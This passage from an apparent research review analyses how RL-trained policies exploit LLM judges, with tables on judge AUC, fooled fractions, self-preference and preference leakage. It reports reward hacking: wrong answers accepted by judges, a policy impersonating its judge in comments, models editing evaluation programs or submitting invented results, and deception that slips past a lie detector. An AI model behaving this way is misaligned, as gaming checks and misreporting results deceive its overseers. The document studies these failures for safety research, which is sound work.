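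Judge AUC measures how well a judge separates correct answers from wrong ones before training starts. It is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A judge that guesses at random would get 0.5.

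The outcome measure is the fooled fraction, which compares the judge's false-positive rate during training (FPR) with its rate at the start (FPR₀):

fooled fraction = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, its rate has risen by 40 points out of a possible 80, so the fooled fraction is 0.5. Because this measure adjusts for the starting rate, a judge that was lenient from the start doesn't automatically count as badly fooled. Wang averaged the fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150 and called the result the plateau.

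### Convincing answers that were still wrong

Average held-out accuracy rose by at most 3.7 percentage points in any combination, and it fell with weak judges. The smaller policy's accuracy dropped from 33% to 9% with the 1.5B Qwen judge and to 2% with the 1B OLMo-2 judge. Meanwhile, the judges accepted more answers in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded acceptance rates. The 3B Qwen judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's held-out answers at the start and 91% at step 150.

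Accuracy on the training problems rose in most runs. Wang checked four of these combinations and found that the policy's random samples had mostly moved closer to its single most probable answer, which was no more likely to be right than before. The higher accuracy in those four is therefore not good evidence of learning.

As a control, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it had not improved under them. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might not have improved in so few steps whatever the reward.

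One accepted answer was to a problem about three people who drew pictures. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge gave this answer 0.82 out of 1.

Most of the accepted mistakes were less simple. In a sample of 220 accepted answers, 127 used a wrong method, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter on average than the ones it rejected, so the policies did not win acceptance by padding.

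The policies had written such answers before training. Wang had two early answers from the smaller policy to a problem about city populations, both wrong. The 3B Qwen judge rejected one, which scored 0.15, and accepted the other, which scored 0.32, above the threshold of 0.24. At step 22, the policy gave another short, confident and wrong answer to the same problem, and it scored 0.68. We would expect this if training reinforces the mistakes the judge already tends to accept.

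### How far each judge gave way

The table shows the results for all 12 combinations. A dash means that Wang did not train that combination.

| Judge | AUC, 0.5B policy | Plateau, 0.5B policy | AUC, 1.5B policy | Plateau, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
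| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | – | – |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 0.99 | – | – |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | – | – | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Judges with a higher AUC generally had lower plateaus. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Wang also calculated the capability gap for each combination, as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. For the smaller policy and the 3B Qwen judge, this is:

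ln(0.844 / 0.156) − ln(0.33 / 0.67) = 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40

A larger gap means a bigger advantage for the judge. The correlation between the gap and the plateau was only −0.30, with an interval from −0.80 to 0.34.

Two comparisons that Wang chose before training anything against the 3B judge also count against the capability-gap account. In the first, the 3B judge had an advantage of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and the 7B judge had an advantage of 1.49 over the larger one. On that account, the smaller policy should have had more trouble, but it reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 in about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger policy, and its plateau was twice as high. In the second, the judge with the larger advantage was again fooled sooner, after 19 steps instead of 37.

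The experiment still can't rule out the capability-gap account statistically. For any one policy, the gap is the log-odds of the AUC minus a constant, so the two measures rank the judges identically. They differ only in how they compare the two policies, and two policies are little evidence. The interval for the difference between the measures' correlations with the depth of exploitation reaches zero. Neither measure correlated clearly with the speed of exploitation.

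### Judge families

Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau, but size did not determine the plateau across families. Among judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters facing the smaller policy, the plateau was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. The policies were also Qwen models, so a shared family did not make the 7B Qwen judge easy to exploit.

AUC explains only part of this variation. The 3B Qwen judge and the 8B Llama judge had almost the same AUC against the smaller policy, but their plateaus were 0.82 and 0.67. Wang used the earlier results to forecast the plateaus of three new judges before seeing their training results. Forecasts based on AUC put the three in the right order, which would happen by chance one time in six. They were off by 0.02 for the 8B Llama judge and by 0.16 for the 7B OLMo-2 judge.

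One reason may be that AUC measures how a judge handles the policy's original answers, while training produces new ones. How far exploitation goes also depends on how the judge grades. Zhou's Qwen3-4B judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, yet it accepted most wrong answers unless it first committed to its own answer. A judge may therefore miss errors that it is able to catch.

The judge's family can also affect how the policy writes. Wang's policies had learned to put the final answer after four hash signs. With the 3B Llama judge, some switched to "The answer is", a common phrasing in Llama models. In two runs with the larger policy, the share of answers with hash signs fell to 29% and 0.2%, but it stayed above 90% in all eight runs with the 3B Qwen judge. In one Llama run, the judge accepted 95% of wrong answers in the new format and 81% of those in the old one, though Wang made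 this comparison only after seeing the results.

Ordinary reinforcement could have caused this change, although it looks as if the policy had worked out which model was judging it. Policies also dropped the hash signs with several other judges. With the 7B OLMo-2 judge, they moved towards boxed answers or long prose, so a change of format alone doesn't identify the judge.

As described earlier, exploits of the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled a 3B Llama judge, while those of the larger Qwen judges partly did. Simple arithmetic slips were about equally common in the answers that fooled each of the three Qwen judges, at 9 to 12 in every 40, so the difference doesn't seem to arise because the weakest judge missed slips that Llama caught.

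### What the policy contributes

In Wang's experiment, the effect of policy size on how quickly the judge was fooled depended on the judge and on the threshold used. Against the 3B Qwen judge, the larger policy took slightly longer to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3 (about 22 steps versus 17). Against the 7B judge, the two policies reached 0.3 at about the same time, but the larger one reached 0.5 much sooner. The 0.5 threshold is just above the level where the fooled fraction plateaus against the 7B judge, so small fluctuations can determine whether and when a run crosses it. After Wang corrected for right answers the scoring program had misread, both policies plateaued at the same level against this judge.

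Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. All three policies, including the original 7B one, reached similar training scores, but the larger two scored higher with the panel of stronger judges. The share of criteria newly credited by GPT-4o-mini that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three. The larger policies therefore gave better answers without exploiting this judge noticeably more.

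The policy's accuracy does limit how much a judge can overstate its performance. The fooled fraction counts only wrong answers, and a better policy writes fewer of them. Zhou derives the overstatement, meaning the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct, as follows:

overstatement = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

If a policy is right 90% of the time, even a judge that accepts everything overstates its accuracy by only 10 points. When Zhou kept Qwen3-4B's accuracy near 20% by suppressing its reasoning, the overstatement reached 74 points. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B solved 84% of a related set of problems, and the overstatement was 9 points because there were far fewer wrong answers, though the judge still accepted 54% of them.

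None of this tests the case that most worries proponents of the capability-gap account, where the policy is clearly stronger than its judge. Wang included one judge smaller than its policy, the 0.6B Qwen3 model against the 1.5B policy. It was exploited at about the same rate as the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, but both plateaus were close to the maximum of 1, which left little room for a difference. The small judge also came from a newer model family and solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, almost as many as the policy's 61%, so it was hardly weaker than the policy. The experiment also covers only one kind of task, policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and judges that answered without reasoning first.

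### Scaling laws for overoptimization

Research on this question began with reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold evaluator. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimized policies against them. The gold score first rose and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, it followed this curve:

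R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. α sets the initial gain, and β determines how quickly overoptimization cancels it. Gao and colleagues could use the same α for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward models grew. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak moves to d = 4.5 and the gain rises to 1.79.

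Policy size had little effect on exploitation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its training score and its gold score was almost the same. This is consistent with the view that the judge sets how far exploitation goes, although Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes.

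Later results are mixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, and that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites the finding that a 6.9B model overoptimizes less than a 1B model under these methods. This finding can't distinguish the two accounts, because these methods have no separate reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger model learning the preferences. The same review cites earlier work in which more capable agents often earned more of a flawed reward and less of the true one, as the capability-gap account predicts.

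Larger judges mostly do better in experiments that vary only the judge. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on reasoning models, describes training one 7B policy against reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy raised its score with the smallest reward model by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the largest, and accuracy on a competition maths exam was about 3% higher.

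The amount of data behind a judge matters as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Once K exceeds log M, letting the policy move further brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimization. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, but raises the limit on real improvement by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

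*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, and it varied both the policy and the judge. It trained Qwen3 policies to write stories, using Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The gold evaluator was a larger Qwen3 judge trained on Reddit votes. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, larger ones produced better-rated 4B policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Based on the gold evaluator's ratings, stories from the policy trained with the 14B judge would beat those from the policy trained with the 4B judge about 72% of the time.

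Policy size also mattered when a 4B judge reasoned before giving its verdict. The 8B policy's gold rating peaked at about step 130 and then fell. The 4B policy's rating peaked around step 320, and the two smaller policies' ratings peaked at about step 460, near the end of training. This is some of the better evidence that stronger policies exploit the same judge sooner. But the pattern did not appear with the judge that gave its verdict directly, where larger policies received higher ratings.

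Raychev and colleagues also give a reason for caution about the judge account. Their reasoning judges were more accurate than their non-reasoning judges on pairs of human-written stories, but the policies trained with them reached lower peak ratings in seven of eight comparisons. One judge that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than its later version, which was 82.3% accurate. However, the gold evaluator may have been biased towards the non-reasoning judges, since it did not reason either. When a different judge compared stories from policies trained with each kind of judge, it preferred those from the non-reasoning side in only 42 of 80 cases.

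Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies were capable enough to manipulate a reward model actively, which they thought theirs were not. The DeepMind policy was capable enough to do this. In the runs without debate, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. Wang's much smaller policies produced only fluent solutions with mistakes in them. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that capability caused this difference, but a stronger policy may find kinds of exploit that a weaker one never tries, even if both fool judges equally often with ordinary wrong answers.

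## Why some models exploit judges better than others

Wang's two policies came from the same family and differed mainly in size. Models from different developers also differ in training data, writing style and amount of reinforcement learning, any of which could explain why one model exploits a judge and another does not. A policy may also score well simply because it is related to its judge.

### What researchers have measured

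An experiment could settle the matter by training several families of policy against several judges and measuring, for each combination, how accurately the policy predicts the judge and, separately, how much score it gains without writing better answers. No published study appears to have done this. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* comes closest. It uses two policies and three judges, and reports both how accurate the policies' forecasts are and how the judges rate their answers. The table shows results for two of the judges on HelpSteer2 after training. Every measure runs from 0 to 1.

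| Judge | Qwen's rating | Llama's rating | Qwen's calibration | Llama's calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.704 | 0.671 | 0.731 | 0.749 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.718 | 0.752 | 0.709 | 0.684 |

GPT-5.4 rated Qwen's answers higher, but Llama forecast GPT-5.4's scores more accurately. With Gemini as the judge, the reverse was true. The differences are small and come from one training run per model, so they could be chance, but they show that the model that forecasts a judge's scores better need not score higher. Each model also forecast the scores of its own answers, which may have been easier or harder to forecast than the other model's. And without a gold evaluator, a higher rating could mean better answers or better exploitation of the judge.

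Scores alone don't show which policies can best predict a judge. As in the earlier example of the two drafts, a policy can score well through habit, while one that could predict its judge perfectly may score lower. Score gains don't show this either. Suppose a judge adds 1 point for headings, which one policy uses in 80% of its answers and another in 20%. If training leads both to use headings every time, the first gains 0.2 points on average and the second 0.8, regardless of how well either can predict the judge.

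### Two direct comparisons of policies

Researchers seldom train different policies on the same judge under the same conditions. Su did so by accident in April 2026, while testing mixtures of rewards. *When the Judge Gets Played* describes GRPO runs with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each model was trained on four mixtures: factual questions graded by GPT-4o, maths problems with a rule-based check, and two blends of these with some unanswerable questions.

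Only Qwen3-4B exploited GPT-4o, and only when it trained on factual questions alone. It did so through formatting. On HotpotQA, the question set it trained on, 59% of its answers had headings and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 22% and 13% in any other run. Adding structure raised the scores of other versions of Qwen3-4B, but when Su had GPT-4o reformat the exploiting version's HotpotQA answers, their score fell by 4 points, apparently because their format was already close to the one GPT-4o scores highest.

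Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family trained with the same reward, did not show this behavior. This is only weak evidence against size as the explanation, because each combination had one run. The results from the blends are also hard to interpret, because factual questions made up only 40% to 45% of them. A policy would need roughly 900 to 1,000 steps to train on as many factual questions as the exploiting policy had by step 400, so those runs may have ended too early to show the same jump.

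The other comparison comes from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. They trained Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They simulated a cheap labeller who usually preferred a lie to the truth unless a lie detector flagged it, and an expensive labeller who checked the flagged answers. They trained reward models on these labels, then trained each policy with its reward model.

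GPT-4o then searched the policies' answers for unnatural text and repeated templates. The Llama policies' answers showed only mild patterns, such as opening with "Certainly" or closing with an offer of more information. Nearly every answer from Qwen3-0.6B began with "Unfortunately", followed by a phrase such as "I must inform you" and then "However". Many of these answers were truthful, so the template seems to have earned reward whatever the content.

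The two pairings of policy and judge ended in different shortcuts, but this doesn't establish that Qwen models are more inclined to take them. Qwen3-0.6B was also the smallest model in the study, so size could explain the difference. In addition, each policy and its reward model started as copies of the same model, so changing the policy also changed the judge.

### General capability and reasoning

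A stronger model could infer more about its judge from the same evidence, write wrong answers that are harder to fault, and think of exploits that a weaker one would never produce by chance. If these abilities explain why models differ, stronger models should exploit a given judge more, and the ranking of models should stay roughly the same across judges.

Some earlier results are consistent with larger models exploiting judges more. Google DeepMind's Gemini policy learned to impersonate its judge, which Wang's small policies never did. Among the story-writing policies, the largest was the first to overoptimize against a reasoning judge.

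Results from frontier models only weakly link success at tasks to exploitation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with files and programming tools, and recorded shortcuts such as reading leaked answers or editing the program that measured the result. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks with no recorded exploits, while OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% and exploited the evaluation in 11.8% of its runs. Across all 13 models, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.26 between success and exploitation. However, success rates ranged only from 76% to 88.5%, and the evaluators were programs rather than language models, so the link could be stronger across a wider range of success rates or with AI judges.

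Capability can also reduce exploitation, because a model that can solve a problem honestly has less to gain from a trick. When Thaman made harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts, the exploit rate rose for every model, including o3 (from 11.8% to 19.6%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (from 0% to 1.2%). In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, small policies likewise exploited their judges only on hard problems. The same effect may partly explain why the undetected deception rate in the lie-detector study, at the detector's strictest setting, fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest.

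To test the explanation properly, researchers could plant the same rare tricks in several sizes of one model, as the Columbia team did with a single size, and train each size against the same judge, with and without written reasoning. If capability matters in its own right, larger models and those that reason in writing should also find exploits that nobody planted, and find them sooner.

### Shared data or lineage with the judge

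A model that shares training data with its judge, or was built from the same earlier model, may also share the judge's preferences. It would then write text the judge scores highly without having to infer those preferences. Unlike general capability, this advantage should appear only with related judges.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, use a formula that separates the two. The average support that judge j gives to candidate c is:

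P(j, c) = μ + aⱼ + b_c + γⱼ_c

Here μ is the overall average, aⱼ is the judge's general leniency, b_c is the candidate's general strength, and γⱼ_c is the effect specific to this judge and candidate. The candidate's capability belongs in b_c, and any lineage it shares with the judge belongs in γⱼ_c. Researchers have looked for γⱼ_c in how judges score their own answers, in policies that learned from models related to the judge, and in models that make the same mistakes as the judge.

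### Self-preference

Language models tend to choose their own answers when they act as judges. This self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting a gold judgment of each answer from the score the judge gives its own answer.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, factual and programming questions with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On competition maths problems where exactly one of the two solutions was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the times it chose its own. But when its own solution was wrong, it still chose it in 86% of cases.

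The two figures are compatible because the model's own answer was seldom wrong. If a judge's own answer is right in 96 of 100 pairs, and it chooses itself in all 96 and in 3 of the other 4, then 97% of its self-preference is justified, even though it chooses itself in 75% of the pairs where it is wrong. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were right to prefer themselves more often, but were also more likely to prefer their own answers when those were wrong. Having the judge write out long reasoning before its verdict reduced this problem.

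Even the 86% may not be favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that when a judge gets a question wrong, it may also be unable to spot anyone else's error on it. The 86% should therefore be compared with how often the judge accepts equally wrong answers from a model of similar ability, but that figure is not given.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate self-preference from differences in answer quality. They paired answers whose scores from two other judges differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10, and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that did not include the judge's own work. Across 20 models, more capable models did not show less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. However, the method relies on the two scoring judges, whose ratings correlated at only 0.66.

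When judges favour their own written answers, they are probably responding mostly to the text itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and telling them who had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%. Labels matter much more when style can't reveal the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models score selections instead of written text, and self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring. A "self" label raised scores and an "other" label lowered them, even when the label was false.

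That would explain why the preference can extend to other models in a judge's family. In *Re-Search* (2026), each of three judges rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two judges did, although the Qwen judge still ranked its own family last. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) found no meaningful favouritism among three judges marking short answers, which leave little room for style.

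Awuni and colleagues provide the cleanest measurement. In 9,312 trials, judges from four model families compared answers from other models in those families, never their own. The table shows how much support each family's answers received, where 50% is average.

| Answers from | Judge from the same family | Judges from other families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
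| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The usual way to measure a judge's bias is to compare its support for its own family with its support for other families. By that measure, Qwen's bias would be 16 points and Yi's slightly below zero, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Comparing different judges on the same answers removes this distortion and shows that the two families are equally biased.

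Familiarity may account for much of the family effect. On average, a judge gave each token a probability of about 50% in answers from models in its own family, compared with 25% in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this, the family effect shrank by 61%, though they do not claim that familiarity caused the effect. The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the order of the answers changed.

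None of these results came from training, where a judge's bonus for models from its own family matters less than on a leaderboard. GRPO compares a policy's answers only with each other, so a bonus that the judge adds equally to all of them has no effect. A shared family can affect training only when some of the policy's answers are more familiar to the judge than others.

### Preference leakage

A policy can also acquire a judge's preferences by training on text generated by the judge or a related model. *Preference Leakage* tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned copies of two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on the answers. The three teacher models then judged the students against each other.

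The preference leakage score measures the percentage by which a student model's win rate when its own teacher is the judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers. If each of two teachers gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other student 40%, each student averages 50%. The score is then 20%, because 60% is one-fifth higher than 50%.

| Teachers acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
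|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The judges in the last row may still have been unfair despite their near-zero values, because the score measures only how much two judges disagree. A pair with similar tastes would get a low score even if both overrated both students.

Leakage was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the teacher, and it almost disappeared when the two came from different model series by the same developer. The smallest student models showed the most leakage, perhaps because they learned little from their teachers except surface features.

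Students matched a judge's preferences more closely when they learned to copy how it writes than when they learned directly which answers it prefers. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, fine-tuning on a teacher's answers gave a score of 23.6%, while DPO on the teacher's verdicts about other models' answers gave 5.2%. Putting four examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt gave −2.7%.

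The judges were only about as good as chance at recognizing their students' work, though a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting had nearly the same effect. The students had picked up a writing style that their teachers happened to like, and could not have learned anything about judging because they had never seen a score.

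A judge can also pick up another model's preferences by training on its verdicts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on GPT-4's verdicts. The resulting judge preferred GPT-4's answers to other models' in 75.3% of comparisons, while people preferred them in 62.8%. A model that learned from GPT-4 might therefore also score well with this judge, even though neither was derived from the other.

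### Similar models and similar mistakes

Judges and policies can also make the same mistakes. A judge without an answer key tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given too.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

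If two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, they would both be right on 25% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 8%, for an expected agreement of 33%. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is 0.4. The published version of the measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so it also counts partial agreement when their top choices differ.

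Nine AI judges marked written answers from 39 models to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama got 51% right on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy.

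Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If that continues, the advantage of resembling the judge will depend less on which company built the policy.

### Whether lineage helps in training

All these results concern scores that judges gave to finished models. Training experiments give little sign that policies exploit a judge more when they are related to it. The 7B Qwen judge was the hardest for Wang's Qwen policies to fool. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* considered using Qwen3.8-27B, a newer relative of its Qwen policy, as a judge. It accepted "Thought process:" as an answer to only 1.5% of problems and accepted almost none of the other fake answers. At that rate, even the most practised policy would have earned a reward only about once in six steps, so the paper left this judge out of training.

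Exploits can also work on judges from a different model family. Zhou trained Gemma-3-12B on its own verdicts and showed the resulting answers to a Qwen judge. In two runs where Gemma had learned to write wrong answers that it then accepted, the share of wrong answers that Qwen accepted rose from 35% to 62% and 64%. In a run where Gemma had not learned this, the share was 31%. In Su's accident, the only policy that exploited GPT-4o was a Qwen model.

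Preference leakage suggests a way to test whether shared lineage helps a model exploit a judge or only raises its starting score. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one model on equal amounts of text from two different teachers, then train every copy against each teacher as the judge, using a gold evaluator to measure real quality. If lineage helps with exploitation, each copy should end up exploiting its own teacher more than the other teacher. If it only raises the starting score, the copies would start with different scores from the same judge but finish with the same score.

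### Habits from before training

Two models with the same knowledge of a judge, or with none, could exploit it to very different degrees because one already used headings, hedged less or refused more often. If so, comparing each model's existing habits with the judge's preferences should predict which models will exploit it most.

This explanation has the best experimental support of the five. In the Columbia study, exposure predicted the first trick in every run that led to exploitation, and the researchers had set the habits themselves.

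The lie-detector study adds evidence from behaviour that nobody deliberately planted. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two measurements to explain how much undetected deception a policy ended up with: how strongly its reward model preferred undetected lies, and how often the policy told them before reinforcement learning. Both mattered, but in 12 of 14 sets of experiments the researchers could not establish statistically that either mattered more. In the other two, the reward model's preference clearly mattered more.

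Starting habits also explain an apparent contradiction in that study. Larger reward models were often better at capturing the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies, yet larger policies ended up more honest because they had been more honest at the start. However, training kept the policies close to their starting points, which would make early habits matter more than in a longer or less constrained run.

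Exposure predicts less well which exploit a policy ends up with, as the Columbia runs showed. It also doesn't explain where the habits came from. Two sources are earlier reinforcement learning and preference leakage, in which a student model that copies its teacher's style picks up habits that the teacher rewards.

To test whether the models' existing habits explain Su's accident, someone could sample the four untrained models on the same factual questions, count the headings and invented context sections, and measure how often GPT-4o accepts wrong answers that contain them. If Qwen3-4B did not produce these accepted wrong answers most often, habits could not explain why it alone exploited the judge. If it did, researchers could fine-tune Qwen3-8B to use this format equally often and see whether it also exploited the judge.

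### The amount and kind of reinforcement learning

A model trained for a long time on rewards from imperfect evaluators may have learned a general strategy, such as looking for what the evaluator checks. If so, it should exploit a new judge sooner than a model trained from the same base model with less of this training.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero allow a fairly direct comparison because they share an architecture and original training data. V3's later training relied mainly on supervised examples, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Thaman recorded exploits in 0.6% of V3's runs and 13.9% of R1-Zero's, with a similar gap in all four task types. In one run, R1-Zero had to build a predictive model. It read the program that checked submissions, found that it never loaded the model, and submitted invented results with an empty file.

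Across models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, those whose training relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited judges more. The judge's supposed preferences also influenced o3 more as its training progressed, which is further evidence of this link, from within a single model.

The amount of reinforcement learning cannot fully explain why models differ, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks, although Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of their training for safety and helpfulness. The behaviour that training rewards may matter more than the length of the training. V3 and R1-Zero also differ in everything that followed their original training, including R1-Zero's lack of supervised examples of good behaviour, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the difference between them.

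Earlier training can also distort experiments. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied reward hacking in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B because most major model families after DeepSeek-R1 had already undergone reinforcement learning, which could interact with new hacking or mask it. Any comparison between Qwen3 and older Llama models has this problem.

An experiment with three copies of one base model would test whether the amount or the kind of reinforcement learning makes models better at exploiting judges. The first copy would train on tasks whose checks have known loopholes, the second would train for equally long on the same tasks with sound checks, and the third would get no reinforcement learning. All three would then face the same unfamiliar language-model judge. If only the first copy exploited the judge quickly, the kind of training would explain the difference. If the first two did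 but the third did not, the amount of training would explain it.

### Knowledge of judges from training text

Language models' training text includes papers on AI judges' preference for long answers, scoring instructions for well-known benchmarks, and advice on how to do well on those benchmarks. A model trained on more of this text could start with a better idea of what its judge rewards. If so, it should be able to predict a judge's biases before seeing any scores, and its behaviour should depend on which judge it expects.

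The experiments with planted documents show that such a route exists, but not whether ordinary training text contains enough about judges to matter.

Results in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* offer weak evidence that earlier exposure to a scoring scheme helps a model predict the scores. Llama-3-8B came out before HelpSteer2, the dataset that supplied the paper's five scoring attributes, and at first it forecast GPT-5.4's scores less accurately than Qwen3-4B did. But the prompt defined all five attributes for both models, and Llama's answers were also much weaker, with a rating of 0.457 against Qwen's 0.644, so it had more overconfidence to correct. After training on 160 prompts, Llama forecast the scores on HelpSteer2 slightly better than Qwen, so any advantage from earlier exposure to the scoring scheme was small enough for a little feedback to erase.

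In a stronger test, researchers would measure a real judge's biases, then give one copy of a model documents that describe them correctly and another copy documents that describe the opposite. Both copies would then train on that judge's scores. The correctly informed copy should predict the judge's choices better on pairs where bias and quality conflict, and should exploit the judge sooner. The researchers would also have to check how often each copy used the features the judge favours before training on the scores began. If the documents had already changed how often, the effect would come from habit rather than from what the model believed about the judge.

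### The explanations against the evidence

One of these causes can also act through another, so it is risky to attribute a difference between two finished models to any single cause.

| Explanation | Strongest evidence for | Strongest evidence against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability and reasoning | A capable Gemini policy impersonated its judge, and small policies did not | Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were equally successful but had exploit rates of 0% and 11.8% | Mixed |
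| Shared data or lineage | Judges favoured their own families by 3.4 to 8.4 points and students of their own by more | Qwen policies found a Qwen judge hardest to fool, and exploits crossed between families | Strong for scores, weak for exploitation in training |
| Habits before training | Exposure named the first exploit in every Columbia run that had one | Exposure often failed to predict the final exploit, and nobody has measured it across families | Strong for small policies |
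| Amount and kind of reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited in 13.9% of runs and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.6% | The two differ in all their later training, and the evaluators were programs | Fairly strong for frontier models, untested across language-model judges |
| Knowledge from training text | Planted documents changed what models did for a judge | Llama caught up with Qwen after 160 prompts, and no one has tested ordinary text | Possible but largely untested |

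## What judge modelling means for reward hacking and its remedies

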